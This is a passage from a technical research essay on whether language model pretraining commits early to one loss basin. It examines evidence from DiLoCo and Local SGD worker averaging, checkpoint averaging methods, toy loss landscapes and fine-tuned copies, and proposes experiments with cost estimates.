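To find a trend, an experimenter would have to locate the commitment point at several model sizes. The Pythia models with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B weights would suit this because each is two to three times as large as the one before, and all were trained on the same data with the same batch size. Running the six-point sweep on all six models would cost about $530,000, including $320,000 for the largest. I would leave out the 14M and 31M models because of their falling accuracy.

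The plan would have four parts:

1. Up to 410 million weights, repeat the sweep with several PolyPythias seeds as parents, to measure how much the commitment point varies between runs of the same size. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million to save compute, so there is no such set of parents for the larger models.
2. At 160 million weights, change the batch size, learning rate and optimizer one at a time. Each variant needs a new parent as well as its siblings, and would cost about $8,000 at the standard batch size.
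3. Train the same small model on four times as much text, which would cost about $33,000 with its siblings. All the Pythia models read the same amount, so comparing their sizes can't show whether the commitment point depends on the length of the run.
4. Fit the trend on the four models up to 1 billion weights, and publish a prediction for the 2.8B and 6.9B models before training any siblings from them.

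The last part would test the extrapolation. If the prediction failed at 6.9 billion weights, there would be little reason to trust it for a much larger model.

Even a successful prediction would leave a wide range of possible commitment points for frontier models. Suppose the commitment point rose from 3% of the run at 70 million weights to 12% at 6.9 billion, doubling with each tenfold increase in size. After four more tenfold increases at that rate, it would reach 192% of the run, so the model would not commit before training ended. If the point instead grew by a factor of 1.5 with each of those four increases, the model would commit about 61% of the way through. Distinguishing those growth rates would require precise measurements at every size. A commitment point that stayed flat or fell across all six sizes would be easier to extrapolate, although a change of optimizer or batch size could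 still break the pattern.

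## Averaging workers' weights in Local SGD and DiLoCo

Full sibling sweeps are too expensive for frontier models, but some pretraining methods produce sibling runs as a by-product. Local SGD trains several copies of a model in parallel and averages their weights at intervals. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a version of Local SGD for language models. After each averaging, the copies start from the same weights and train on different text until the next one, so each copy's training over that interval is a very short sibling run. If the averaged model predicts text well, the copies probably stayed connected at least until they were averaged.

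### One round of training

In ordinary data-parallel training, groups of processors each compute a gradient on part of the batch and then average their gradients. They do this at every step, so their copies of the model never differ. The constant exchange is slow when the processors sit in different data centers. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced it by letting the copies, called workers, train separately for hundreds of steps. A round goes like this:

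1. Each of M workers loads the same shared weights.
2. Each worker takes H steps on its own share of the data, usually with AdamW, a close variant of Adam.
3. Each worker subtracts the shared weights from its new weights and sends off the difference.
4. A coordinator averages the M differences.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses the average difference to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

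In the simplest form of Local SGD, the fifth step adds the average difference and does nothing else, so the new shared model is the plain average of the workers. DiLoCo's outer optimizer instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds. If Δ is the average difference, v the accumulated momentum and W the shared weights, the update is

v ← μv + Δ, then W ← W + η(Δ + μv).

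Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and four workers finish with 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The plain average is 0.98, so Δ is −0.02. If v was −0.05 from earlier rounds, it becomes −0.065, and the new shared weight is 1.00 + 0.7 × (−0.02 − 0.0585) = 0.945. This is lower than any worker's value, so the shared model can end up well outside the region between the workers.

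This complicates the link to loss barriers, which depend on the loss at blends of the workers' weights, including their plain average. DiLoCo computes that average but then moves past it to get the shared model.

Each worker also keeps its own Adam running averages from round to round, so the workers start each round after the first with the same weights but different optimizer states. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing the optimizer states too, but this tripled the amount of data sent and brought no significant improvement.

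If a single round lasted for the whole run and the outer step were a plain average, DiLoCo would average full-length siblings once, at the end. Basin commitment requires a low loss at that average. Real DiLoCo runs use much shorter rounds, and how close they come to that test depends on H, the number of local steps per round.

### Loss at different intervals, sizes and stages

The main 2023 experiment by Douillard and colleagues used a model with 150 million weights and C4, a collection of web text. A single copy trained for 24,000 steps, then eight workers continued from it for another 64,000, synchronizing every 500 steps. Each worker trained on a different cluster of similar documents, which made the task harder. The final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training on the same amount of data. With randomly divided text it was 15.08, so the workers could train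 on rather different text for 500 steps without making the averaged model worse.

DiLoCo also varied H from 50 to 2,000. Perplexity rose with H, but at 1,000 it was only 2.9% higher than at 50, a difference of about 0.03 nats in loss.

One DiLoCo experiment comes closer to long separation. It simulated network failures by discarding each worker's update with a fixed probability, and a worker whose update was lost continued from its own weights for another 500 steps. Even when half of the updates were lost and the workers trained on different clusters of data, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. If updates were lost independently, a run with 8 workers and 128 rounds would include about one stretch of ten rounds, or 5,000 steps, in which a worker never synchronized. However, that worker would make up only a small part of the average when it returned. Losing more updates also caused temporary spikes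 in perplexity, which could be signs that the workers' solutions were briefly disconnected.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison on models with 35 million to 10 billion weights. Each model trained on 20 tokens per weight in total, regardless of the number of workers, and the workers synchronized every 30 steps. The losses below are in nats on held-out text.

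| Weights | Data-parallel | 1 worker | 4 workers | 8 workers | 4 workers minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 0.072 |
| 180M | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 0.038 |
| 550M | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 0.028 |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 0.015 |
| 4B | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.230 | – | 0.011 |
| 10B | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | 0.010 |

DiLoCo with one worker averages nothing, but it still applies the outer momentum every 30 steps, and its loss was slightly lower than data-parallel training's at every size. The outer optimizer therefore helps even without averaging, so comparing multi-worker DiLoCo with data-parallel training understates how much splitting the work raises the loss. The last column is a better estimate of that increase. It includes the effect of smaller batches, since four workers divide one batch between them.

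The penalty falls steadily as models grow, which suggests that large models tolerate averaging better, but the learning rates fell too. In the power law that Charles and colleagues fitted for four workers, the best inner learning rate drops by a factor of about 28 between 35 million and 2.4 billion weights. Workers that take smaller steps may end up closer together, which could also explain the smaller penalty. The Pythia models have the same confound.

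Charles and colleagues then tried synchronization intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst loss. Among longer intervals, loss rose with the interval, but less in larger models. They didn't retune the inner learning rate for each interval, which may explain part of the increase.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports the largest and most recent of these experiments. Douillard and Charles are among the leads of the team, which works at Google, so the three sets of results are not independent. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and synchronizes one per step, without making the workers wait for one another. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights trained this way matched data-parallel training on benchmarks. However, this is a weaker test of connectivity than the 2023 experiment, because each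 fragment normally returns to a shared value every 24 steps.

The stage of training matters less than the image-classifier results suggest. Douillard and colleagues started the parallel phase at step 0, 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 of an 88,000-step run. Starting from random weights raised the final perplexity by only 0.1. This surprised them, because earlier work on ImageNet had found that Local SGD performed worse without ordinary training first. The ImageNet networks in the sibling tests were also slow to become stable.

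The final perplexity can't show that language models are connected from the start, because workers that separated badly in the first few rounds would have had the rest of the run to recover. Starting parallel training at step 0 also used 31% more compute than starting at step 24,000, because all eight workers ran for longer, and the result was still slightly worse. Early parallel steps were evidently less productive, which could reflect instability or only the smaller benefit of large batches early in training.

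### How workers drift apart

Workers start from the same weights, and how far apart they move depends on how much their weight changes have in common. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that these changes were almost perpendicular to one another, except in the embeddings (the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers).

If eight workers each move a distance R in perpendicular directions, any two end up 1.41R apart, and each is 0.94R from the plain average. The average is only 0.35R from the shared starting weights, closer than it is to any worker, because the average of M perpendicular changes of length R has length R/√M. A good loss at the average is therefore less impressive than it seems, since the starting model was already good.

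Short steps could also explain, without any loss barrier, the poor results that Douillard and colleagues got from plain averaging. Momentum makes up some of the lost length. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate rises with both the number of workers and the interval between averages, although one might expect workers that have drifted further apart to need a smaller update.

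The Decoupled DiLoCo Team restores the length directly with radial-directional averaging, which averages the lengths and directions of the changes separately and then multiplies the results. In the perpendicular example, the shared weights would move 2.8 times as far as under plain averaging, in the same direction. With 8 workers, neither method was consistently better. With 16, radial-directional averaging greatly improved benchmark scores when applied to all weights except the embeddings.

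*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) treats the outer step as a case of model merging, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one model. It tests merging methods as replacements for the average, mostly on a model with 178 million weights. TIES and DARE, which discard part of each worker's change, came close to plain averaging when they discarded 10% and did worse as they discarded more. Iso-C did better. It adds up the workers' changes to each weight matrix, breaks the sum into independent directions, and gives every direction the same strength. Without momentum, it outperformed standard DiLoCo. IsoLoCo, a version with momentum, increased its lead as the number of workers grew, in tests with up to 128 workers.

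The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also tried TIES and Iso-C and found them worse than averaging. They suggest that those methods suit models that have trained separately for a long time on different data, while their own system merges a fragment at nearly every step. Some other ways of combining the same workers do recover part of the lost quality. Since a new rule for combining the workers' changes doesn't move the workers closer together, this suggests that some of the quality lost by adding workers comes from averaging canceling out their progress.

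*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) asks in which directions workers separate. The theory treats the loss as locally quadratic and the curvature as constant within a round. For a direction with curvature λ, the variance of a worker's distance from the average is approximately

η²σ²(1 − 1/M) × [1 + (1 − ηλ)² + (1 − ηλ)⁴ + …], with H terms in the brackets.

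Here η is the inner learning rate and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. Noise tends to be larger where the loss curves more sharply, so the workers' weights tend to differ most in sharp directions. Dimlioglu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small networks, including a two-layer transformer that classified sentence sentiment, mostly using four workers and five local steps.

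When workers' weights differ in this way, their average has a lower loss than the workers do. Suppose the loss in one direction is 50x² and two workers are at 0.1 and −0.1. Each worker has a loss of 0.5, and their average has a loss of 0, so the loss barrier between them is −0.5.

Five steps are too few to show how workers behave over a full round, though. The bracketed sum changes very differently with H depending on the curvature:

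| Curvature in the direction | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, ηλ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Flat, ηλ = 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Curving slightly downward, ηλ = −0.01 | 5.2 | 85 | about 1 million |

In sharp directions the disagreement between workers stops growing almost immediately, because the slope keeps pulling each worker back, while in flat directions it keeps growing. Where the loss curves downward, small differences grow exponentially, which could put siblings in separate basins. The last figure is far outside the range where the approximation holds, but five steps would show hardly any sign of the later growth.

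*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures drift during training and adjusts the interval between synchronizations in response. It logs D, the mean squared distance that workers move in a round, and C, which is the number of workers M times the squared length of their average change, divided by D. C equals M when all the workers make the same change and 1 when their changes are perpendicular. Disagreement makes up 1 − C/M of D, so with eight workers and C = 1, seven eighths of D is disagreement. The controller lengthens the interval when D and C look normal for the run and shortens it when they don't. It reduced the number of synchronizations by 27% compared with DiLoCo, with a slightly lower mean training loss.

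He and colleagues state that later stages of training tolerate longer intervals between averaging steps, and they attribute this to the lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. An earlier method they cite, the Quadratic Synchronization Rule, makes the interval proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth lengthens the interval a hundredfold. If workers moved as random walks, this rule would keep the distance between them constant, so it serves the same purpose here as the null hypothesis for sibling runs. Tolerance for longer intervals would suggest commitment only if it grew faster than 1/η².

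### What a good average shows

If workers fell into separate basins within a round, their average could have a loss several nats higher, as the blends of Pythia models did, and the next round would start from that worse model. This is hard to reconcile with DiLoCo nearly matching the data-parallel baseline round after round. DiLoCo is therefore good evidence that siblings usually stay connected for hundreds of steps, at least after an initial period of ordinary training and at the sizes tested. For the 150-million-weight model, the evidence extends to about 2,000 steps.

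It is weaker evidence about how flat the loss is between workers. Charles and colleagues measured the loss of the latest shared model and did not report each worker's loss. The final loss is also least informative about the period that matters most, because by the end of their runs the learning rate had fallen to 5% of its peak and the workers' weights could barely move apart within a round. A moderate loss barrier earlier in training could have gone unnoticed if the next round repaired the damage.

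The larger difference is in duration. A sibling spawned a fifth of the way through a Pythia run trains for about 115,000 steps without returning to shared weights, 230 times as long as a 500-step round. Each synchronization removes the separation between workers, so slow instabilities don't have time to appear. If ηλ is −0.0001 along some direction, a difference between two workers would grow by about 5% over 500 steps, and averaging would remove it. Over 50,000 steps without averaging, it would grow about 150-fold. Averaging every 500 steps would therefore be as likely to succeed in a model with many such directions as in one that had committed to a solution.

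If pretraining commits to a solution early, averaging should also work after workers train separately for long stretches, but no published DiLoCo result tests this. The longest intervals between averaging in the sweeps were 2,000 steps, for a small model, and 300 steps, in the scaling-law study. In the simulated network failures, workers went longer without averaging only by chance and a few at a time.

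### The nanochat failure

An averaged model with a low loss could still be damaged in ways that the loss does not measure. Acker, Becker and colleagues reported such a case in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025). Nanochat is a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy for training a chat model from raw text and running it in a working interface, for about $100. Acker and colleagues trained its 550-million-weight model with eight workers that synchronized every 100 steps. They then trained it further, first mainly on dialogues and then on supervised examples. A hybrid version used DiLoCo only for pretraining and ordinary data-parallel training afterwards.

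The pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 nats higher than in the standard run, although the abstract describes it as competitive and the curves were smooth. A combined benchmark score for the pretrained model was 0.179, compared with 0.207 for the standard run. The difference was much larger after the later stages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
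|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel throughout | 43.6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| DiLoCo throughout | 24.0 | 24.3 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| DiLoCo, then data-parallel | 24.7 | 26.0 | 24.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

ARC and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, usually with four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Both models that began with DiLoCo were guessing.

Acker and colleagues attribute this to representation drift. They propose that each worker's internal representation of words shifts during a round, and that averaging produces a model that still predicts tokens well but whose representations no longer fit together. They call the damage irreversible because returning to data-parallel training did not repair the hybrid model.

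The scaling-law work by Charles and colleagues seems to contradict these results, but its models had no instruction training, so it can't show whether DiLoCo models would learn to follow instructions. It found that they did about as well as data-parallel models on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy. It does show that the nanochat run was already abnormal in pretraining. At the same size and with the same number of workers, Charles and colleagues measured a loss gap of 0.045 nats, less than a third of the gap that Acker and colleagues measured, although Acker and colleagues present the two as consistent. The nanochat run's longer interval between averaging steps probably accounts for part of the difference.

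The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested the later stages by giving the same light post-training to models with 5 billion weights, each pretrained on a trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, the data-parallel model scored 21.4 and the DiLoCo model 18.6. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 23.8 and 35.4. Their multilingual and coding scores were about equal. A third model, pretrained with DiLoCo under simulated hardware failures, scored 28.7 on GSM8K, so differences of several points between single runs may be noise. The lower MMLU-Pro score could still reflect a real difference, but none of the scores collapsed. The team explains the nanochat result by saying that the model was already worse after pretraining and that post-training doesn't close such gaps.

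That explanation seems incomplete. Judging by the data-parallel losses that Charles and colleagues report, halving the number of weights at this size would produce a gap of roughly 0.15 to 0.20 nats. A model half the size would probably score lower, but it seems unlikely to fall to chance on three tests.

Drift could explain a collapse, but the evidence for drift is indirect. Acker and colleagues did not measure the distance between workers or compare their embeddings. The workers returned to shared weights every 100 steps, so any drift would have had to persist through hundreds of averagings. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's exception for embeddings is, if anything, evidence against drift. Changes that are not close to perpendicular probably point in similar directions, which would mean that workers agree most on the embeddings.

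An implementation fault or poor settings seem more likely. Acker and colleagues took their outer settings from the scaling-law study, which used AdamW and synchronized every 30 steps in its main experiments, but they synchronized every 100 steps and used Muon as well as AdamW. Their formula for the outer update is ordinary momentum, although the text calls it Nesterov. A fault in saving the pretrained model, or in loading it for the next stage, would affect both DiLoCo versions in the same way, and its effects would look irreversible. The hybrid version can't rule this out because it starts from DiLoCo's pretrained weights. The researchers also appear to have run each method only once.

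A run with one worker would help decide between these explanations. It would use all of the DiLoCo code but average nothing, so disagreement between workers could not cause drift. Charles and colleagues found that this setup does at least as well as data-parallel training. If the one-worker model also collapsed after instruction training, the cause would be the code or the settings. If it did well while the eight-worker model collapsed again, the drift explanation would be more likely, and a second run with synchronization every 10 steps could test whether the damage grows with the interval. Each nanochat run takes about four hours on eight H100 chips.

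### Turning a DiLoCo run into a test

A DiLoCo run could provide much better evidence about connectivity with a few extra measurements. At each synchronization, the coordinator would use the same million tokens of held-out text to measure:

1. the loss of each worker before it resets;
2. the loss of the workers' plain average;
3. the loss of the shared model after the outer step.

If the loss of the plain average were lower than the workers' mean loss, that would mean averaging removed noise inside a shared bowl. If it were higher by more than 0.02 nats, the threshold proposed earlier for sibling runs, that would mean the workers had begun to separate. If the plain average did well but the shared model did badly, the outer step had overshot. These comparisons would distinguish separation from overshooting, which would look like the same spike in an ordinary loss curve.

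In the 2023 experiment, eight workers processed about 2.1 billion tokens per round. Evaluating ten models on a million tokens each, without computing gradients, would add only about 0.2% to the compute. The coordinator should also evaluate the midpoints of a few pairs of workers, because the average of all eight is not the midpoint between any two.

Logging alone covers only the interval that the run uses. To find how long workers can train without synchronizing, an experimenter would vary H at several points in training. One set of four workers could test several values of H by starting from a saved checkpoint and training separately for 10,000 steps. The experimenter could measure their plain average after 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps. On Pythia, doing this from six checkpoints would take about as much compute as 1.7 full training runs, or roughly $3,200 for the 410-million-weight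 model at the prices used earlier.

The result at each checkpoint would be a tolerated interval, the longest stretch of steps before the average becomes more than 0.02 nats worse than the workers. Under the null hypothesis, this interval would grow with 1/η², which rises by only about 20% over the first fifth of the run on the learning rate schedule assumed earlier for Pythia. An increase from 300 steps near the start to more than 10,000 at the 20% mark would be far larger than that. To remove the effect of the schedule entirely, the experimenter could repeat the sweep with the same fixed learning rate at every checkpoint.

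A run has committed when the tolerated interval extends to the end of training. Stretches of 10,000 steps, like the shortened sibling runs described earlier, can rule out checkpoints but can't confirm that the run has committed at the remaining ones.

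## Averaging checkpoints from a single run

DiLoCo averages copies of a model that train side by side. Developers can also average checkpoints that one run saved at different times, and the result often has a lower loss than the latest checkpoint. Averages of models from different basins usually do badly, so the lower loss might suggest that the run has already settled in its final basin.

### Three ways to average

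Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), the method of *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), gives every sampled checkpoint equal weight. If A(n) is the average of the first n checkpoints and W is the next one, the update is

A(n + 1) = [n·A(n) + W] / (n + 1).

Checkpoint sampling usually starts about three quarters of the way through training, with a learning rate that stays high or cycles so that the weights keep moving. According to *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), SGD tends to travel through a region of good solutions without reaching its center, and the averaged weights lie closer to that center.

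The exponential moving average (EMA) updates at short intervals, often every step, and favors recent weights:

A(t) = β·A(t − 1) + (1 − β)·W(t), with β between 0 and 1.

An exponential moving average with decay β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is 10 steps for β = 0.9 and 10,000 for β = 0.9999. Averaging over more steps removes more noise, but Block and Zhang (2025) point out in *EMA Without the Lag* that old weights make the average lag behind the run.

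Latest weight averaging (LAWA) takes the k most recent checkpoints, spaced ν steps apart, and weights them equally:

A(t) = [W(t) + W(t − ν) + … + W(t − (k − 1)ν)] / k.

With k = 5 and ν = 1,000, LAWA's averaging window covers 4,000 steps. Because old checkpoints drop out of the window, LAWA can start much earlier in training than SWA. Training continues from the unaveraged weights, so LAWA does not affect the run. In DiLoCo, by contrast, workers restart from their shared weights.

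### LAWA on nanoGPT-2 and Pythia

Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023), in *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, tested LAWA on three nanoGPT-2 models, which are small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2. They set the learning rates ten times higher than a tuned configuration and doubled the batch size. After 70,000 steps, the losses on held-out text were as follows, in nats:

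| Weights | Peak learning rate | Last checkpoint | EMA | SWA | LAWA, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.006 | 2.963 | 2.949 | 2.952 | 2.917 |
| 355M | 0.003 | 2.855 | 2.845 | 2.837 | 2.819 |
| 770M | 0.002 | 2.977 | 2.968 | 2.961 | 2.908 |

LAWA lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.07 nats, and wider spacing between checkpoints lowered it more, especially in the larger models. The largest model ended with the highest loss, so its learning rate was probably too high, and averaging may have partly compensated for that. The comparison with EMA is also weak, because β = 0.9 averages over only about ten steps of a 70,000-step run.

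In a separate comparison, the 125-million-weight model gained more from averaging at a learning rate of 0.006 than at the tuned rate of 0.0006. The gains were largest in the early and middle parts of training and shrank as the learning rate decayed.

For Pythia, Sanyal and colleagues averaged five published checkpoints at a time, starting at step 21,000, or 15% of the run. They reported perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Converted to nats, the reductions in loss were:

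| Model | Peak learning rate | Step 48,000 | Step 60,000 | Step 105,000 | Step 141,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.0003 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.00016 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00012 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.00012 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

A third of the way through the run, averaging checkpoints thousands of steps apart produced a better model than the latest checkpoint alone. By the end, the gain had almost disappeared.

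### Averaging in recent large models

Developers now average checkpoints at much larger scale, mostly from runs that hold the learning rate constant for a long stretch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, studied ByteDance models with up to 200 billion weights. In a model with 100 billion weights, averaging raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 54.3 to 61.6. They also trained a 13-billion-weight model for 1.4 trillion tokens, then continued one copy at a constant learning rate and another with a decaying one. Averages from the constant-rate copy were better than the decayed model at first and about as good later.

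Early in training, at 204 billion tokens, their average of ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart was worse than the latest checkpoint alone. The oldest checkpoint in the average came from 60 billion tokens, when the model was much less trained. They attribute the result to unstable early weights. It could reflect a loss barrier between the checkpoints, or only the inclusion of much worse models.

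Several developers have built averaging into their training recipes. According to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), Ant Group trained Ling 2.0, a series of models with up to a trillion weights, at a constant learning rate and averaged checkpoints instead of decaying the rate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that while the learning rate was constant, averages from Nvidia's 121-billion-weight model scored 2 to 4 points higher across 12 benchmarks than the corresponding checkpoints. The gap had nearly closed by the end of the learning rate decay, but Nvidia still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as the final base model. The released version of A.X K2 is an average of its last six checkpoints, which were only 25 steps apart, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

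*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that an average of 13 late checkpoints ranked best among the averages tested, but the developers kept a single checkpoint as their main model.

Studies disagree on whether averaging can replace learning rate decay. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a 16-billion-weight model and found that averaging scored 1.3 points higher overall. The team chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they used for the comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that a decaying schedule consistently did better than averaging without one. Nvidia's developers reproduced the advantage of averaging on a smaller model for a window of about 500 billion tokens, but not for windows of 1 or 1.5 trillion.

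### Imitating a lower learning rate

Averaging can lower the loss because it imitates learning rate decay. Tian and colleagues show this by writing each checkpoint as an earlier one plus the updates that followed. Suppose a run starts at W and makes two updates, d₁ and d₂, so that its checkpoints are W, W + d₁ and W + d₁ + d₂. Their equal average is

W + ⅔d₁ + ⅓d₂.

An equal average of three consecutive checkpoints includes two thirds of the first update between them and one third of the second, as if the learning rate had been falling. This only approximates real decay, because a run with a lower learning rate would reach different weights and compute different gradients at those weights.

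Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, found evidence for this explanation late in the training of a 124-million-weight model. The loss at the midpoint between checkpoints 500 steps apart was lower than at either checkpoint. When they averaged checkpoints in groups of eight, the loss fell steadily from each average to the next. They think the weights bounce between the steep walls of a valley while drifting slowly along its floor, and that averaging removes the bouncing.

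Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, varied the final learning rate of small nanochat models. When the rate fell to 5% of its peak, a full average of recent checkpoints was slightly worse than the last checkpoint, and the best blend of the two gave the average a weight of about 40%. Raising the final rate to 15% made the last checkpoint worse but improved the blend.

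The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of commitment. Every run has committed by its last step, yet the gains on Pythia were smallest at that step, because a low learning rate had left little noise for averaging to remove. A run at a high learning rate could show a large gain long before it had committed.

### A valley that forks

A successful average shows that the loss stays low between its checkpoints. In *QAM*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) averaged up to 40 checkpoints from a 9-billion-weight model, covering a window of 93,600 steps at a constant learning rate. By comparison, the longest interval in the DiLoCo sweeps was 2,000 steps. With one of the three weighting schemes in *QAM*, averages over the longer windows beat the latest checkpoint in 45 of 60 benchmark comparisons across this model and a 3-billion-weight one.

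But all these checkpoints lie on one path, and siblings may leave that path in different directions. Consider a model with only two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ¼(x − y²)² + ⅛(4 − x)².

The first term creates a valley that runs along y = 0 where x is negative and forks into two curved arms, y = √x and y = −√x, where x is positive. The second term draws training towards x = 4. The best solutions are therefore (4, 2) and (4, −2), which both have zero loss.

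Suppose noise leaves one checkpoint at (−1, 0.4) and the next at (−1, −0.4). Each has a loss of 3.46, while their average, (−1, 0), has a loss of 3.38. Averaging lowers the loss even though the run has not reached the fork and could still enter either arm.

Suppose we spawn two siblings at (−1, 0) and noise sends one into each arm. The table gives the loss along the line from the spawn point to one final model and along the line between the two final models.

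| Position on the line | Spawn point to (4, 2) | (4, 2) to (4, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.38 | 0 |
| One quarter | 1.76 | 2.25 |
| Halfway | 0.84 | 4.00 |
| Three quarters | 0.26 | 2.25 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

By symmetry, the line from the spawn point to (4, −2) has the same losses as the line to (4, 2). The shared checkpoint is therefore connected to both final models, which have a barrier of 4 between them. Later checkpoints on each arm are also connected to that arm's final model.

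The ridge between the arms is x²/4 high, so it rises from 0.06 at x = 0.5 to 4 at x = 4. Noise can push a run across it just after the fork, but the ridge soon becomes too high to cross, and the run is then committed to one arm. You can't tell from the run's own checkpoints when this happens, because they all lie on one side of the ridge.

Wang and colleagues prove that a complete record of one run's checkpoints, gradients and loss values does not determine the loss elsewhere. They construct two losses on which ordinary gradient descent produces identical records, but under a different learning rate schedule the two runs end in different places. The difference is small, on the order of the cube of the step size, and the proof concerns a changed schedule, not changed noise.

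Averaging would be stronger evidence of commitment if training had stopped making progress and the weights only wandered, with movement that was statistically the same forwards and backwards in time. Checkpoints from 1,000 steps before and 1,000 steps after a given point would then be related in the same way as two siblings that spawned there and trained for 1,000 steps. These conditions may roughly hold late in a long phase at a constant learning rate, in which case the 93,600-step window is modest evidence that siblings spawned in the middle of it would stay connected for about 46,800 steps. They fail early in pretraining, when the loss is still falling quickly and the question of commitment matters most.

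### Comparing each checkpoint with the final one

Public model suites make it possible to measure the loss barrier between each earlier checkpoint and the final model of the same run without any training. Pythia has 153 checkpoints before the final one. Evaluating 25 points on the line from each of these to the final model, with a million tokens per point, would take about 3.8 billion tokens of prediction, or 0.4% of the compute of a full training run. For Pythia-1B, that is about $20 at the prices used earlier.

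No one appears to have published this test on a language model. The closest work is *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which defines a barrier between consecutive checkpoints for models with 60 to 350 million weights. It interprets a flat line between two checkpoints as a sign that both lie in the same wide basin. Flat lines between every consecutive pair can't show that the first checkpoint is connected to the last.

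An early checkpoint has a much higher loss than the final model, so this test needs the version of the barrier that Kwok and colleagues used, which corrects for unequal end losses. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a study of networks that generalize long after fitting their training data, uses the same version. It also helps to record whether the loss ever rises above the early checkpoint's. If the loss is 4.0 at the early checkpoint, 3.8 at the midpoint and 2.0 at the final model, the measured barrier is 0.8, even though the loss may never rise above 4.0.

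Suppose Pythia's barrier to the final model is 3 nats at step 2,000 and below 0.02 from step 10,000 onwards. The random-walk estimate used for siblings predicts a fall of only about 14% between those steps, so the shorter remaining distance could not explain such a large drop. The drop would suggest that the run had finished its sharpest turns by step 10,000, and that steps around then are good places to spawn siblings. It would not show that those siblings would end in the same basin, because the spawn point in the forked valley also passes this test.

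A high barrier to the final model doesn't rule out commitment either. If we keep the same valley but replace the second term of the loss with ⅛(y + 2)², training is drawn towards (4, −2), the only solution. A run starting at (4, 2) has to follow the valley round its bend, and every sibling ends in the same place. Yet the loss at the midpoint of the straight line from start to finish is 4.5, which is 3.5 above the average loss at the two ends.

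Individual checkpoints can also be unusual. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that interpolating between saved copies of Pythia-1B's output weights works less well near step 116,000 than elsewhere. Sanyal and colleagues found two spikes in perplexity in Pythia-6.9B. A rise in the barrier at one checkpoint should therefore count as evidence only if neighboring checkpoints show it too. PolyPythias provides a further control, since the barrier between one seed's checkpoints and another seed's final model should stay high throughout training.

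Running this test alongside a full sibling sweep on a small model, such as Pythia-70M, could make it more useful. If the barrier to the final model and the barrier between siblings fell at the same step in several runs and at several model sizes, the barrier to the final model might serve as a rough substitute for siblings in models too expensive to retrain. If it fell thousands of steps earlier, it would be useful only for choosing when to spawn siblings.

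## Loss barriers and generalization strategies in fine-tuned models

Few teams train siblings during pretraining, but anyone who fine-tunes the same pretrained model several times produces them. Their spawn point is the last step of pretraining, and they then train on a narrow new task instead of the pretraining text. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) draw the same comparison in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*.

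In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuned copies of a language model can end up in separate loss basins. If pretraining had already determined the basin, all the copies should be linearly connected, as earlier work had found for image classifiers. On one task, the basin also predicted which shortcut a copy relied on.

### From barriers to clusters

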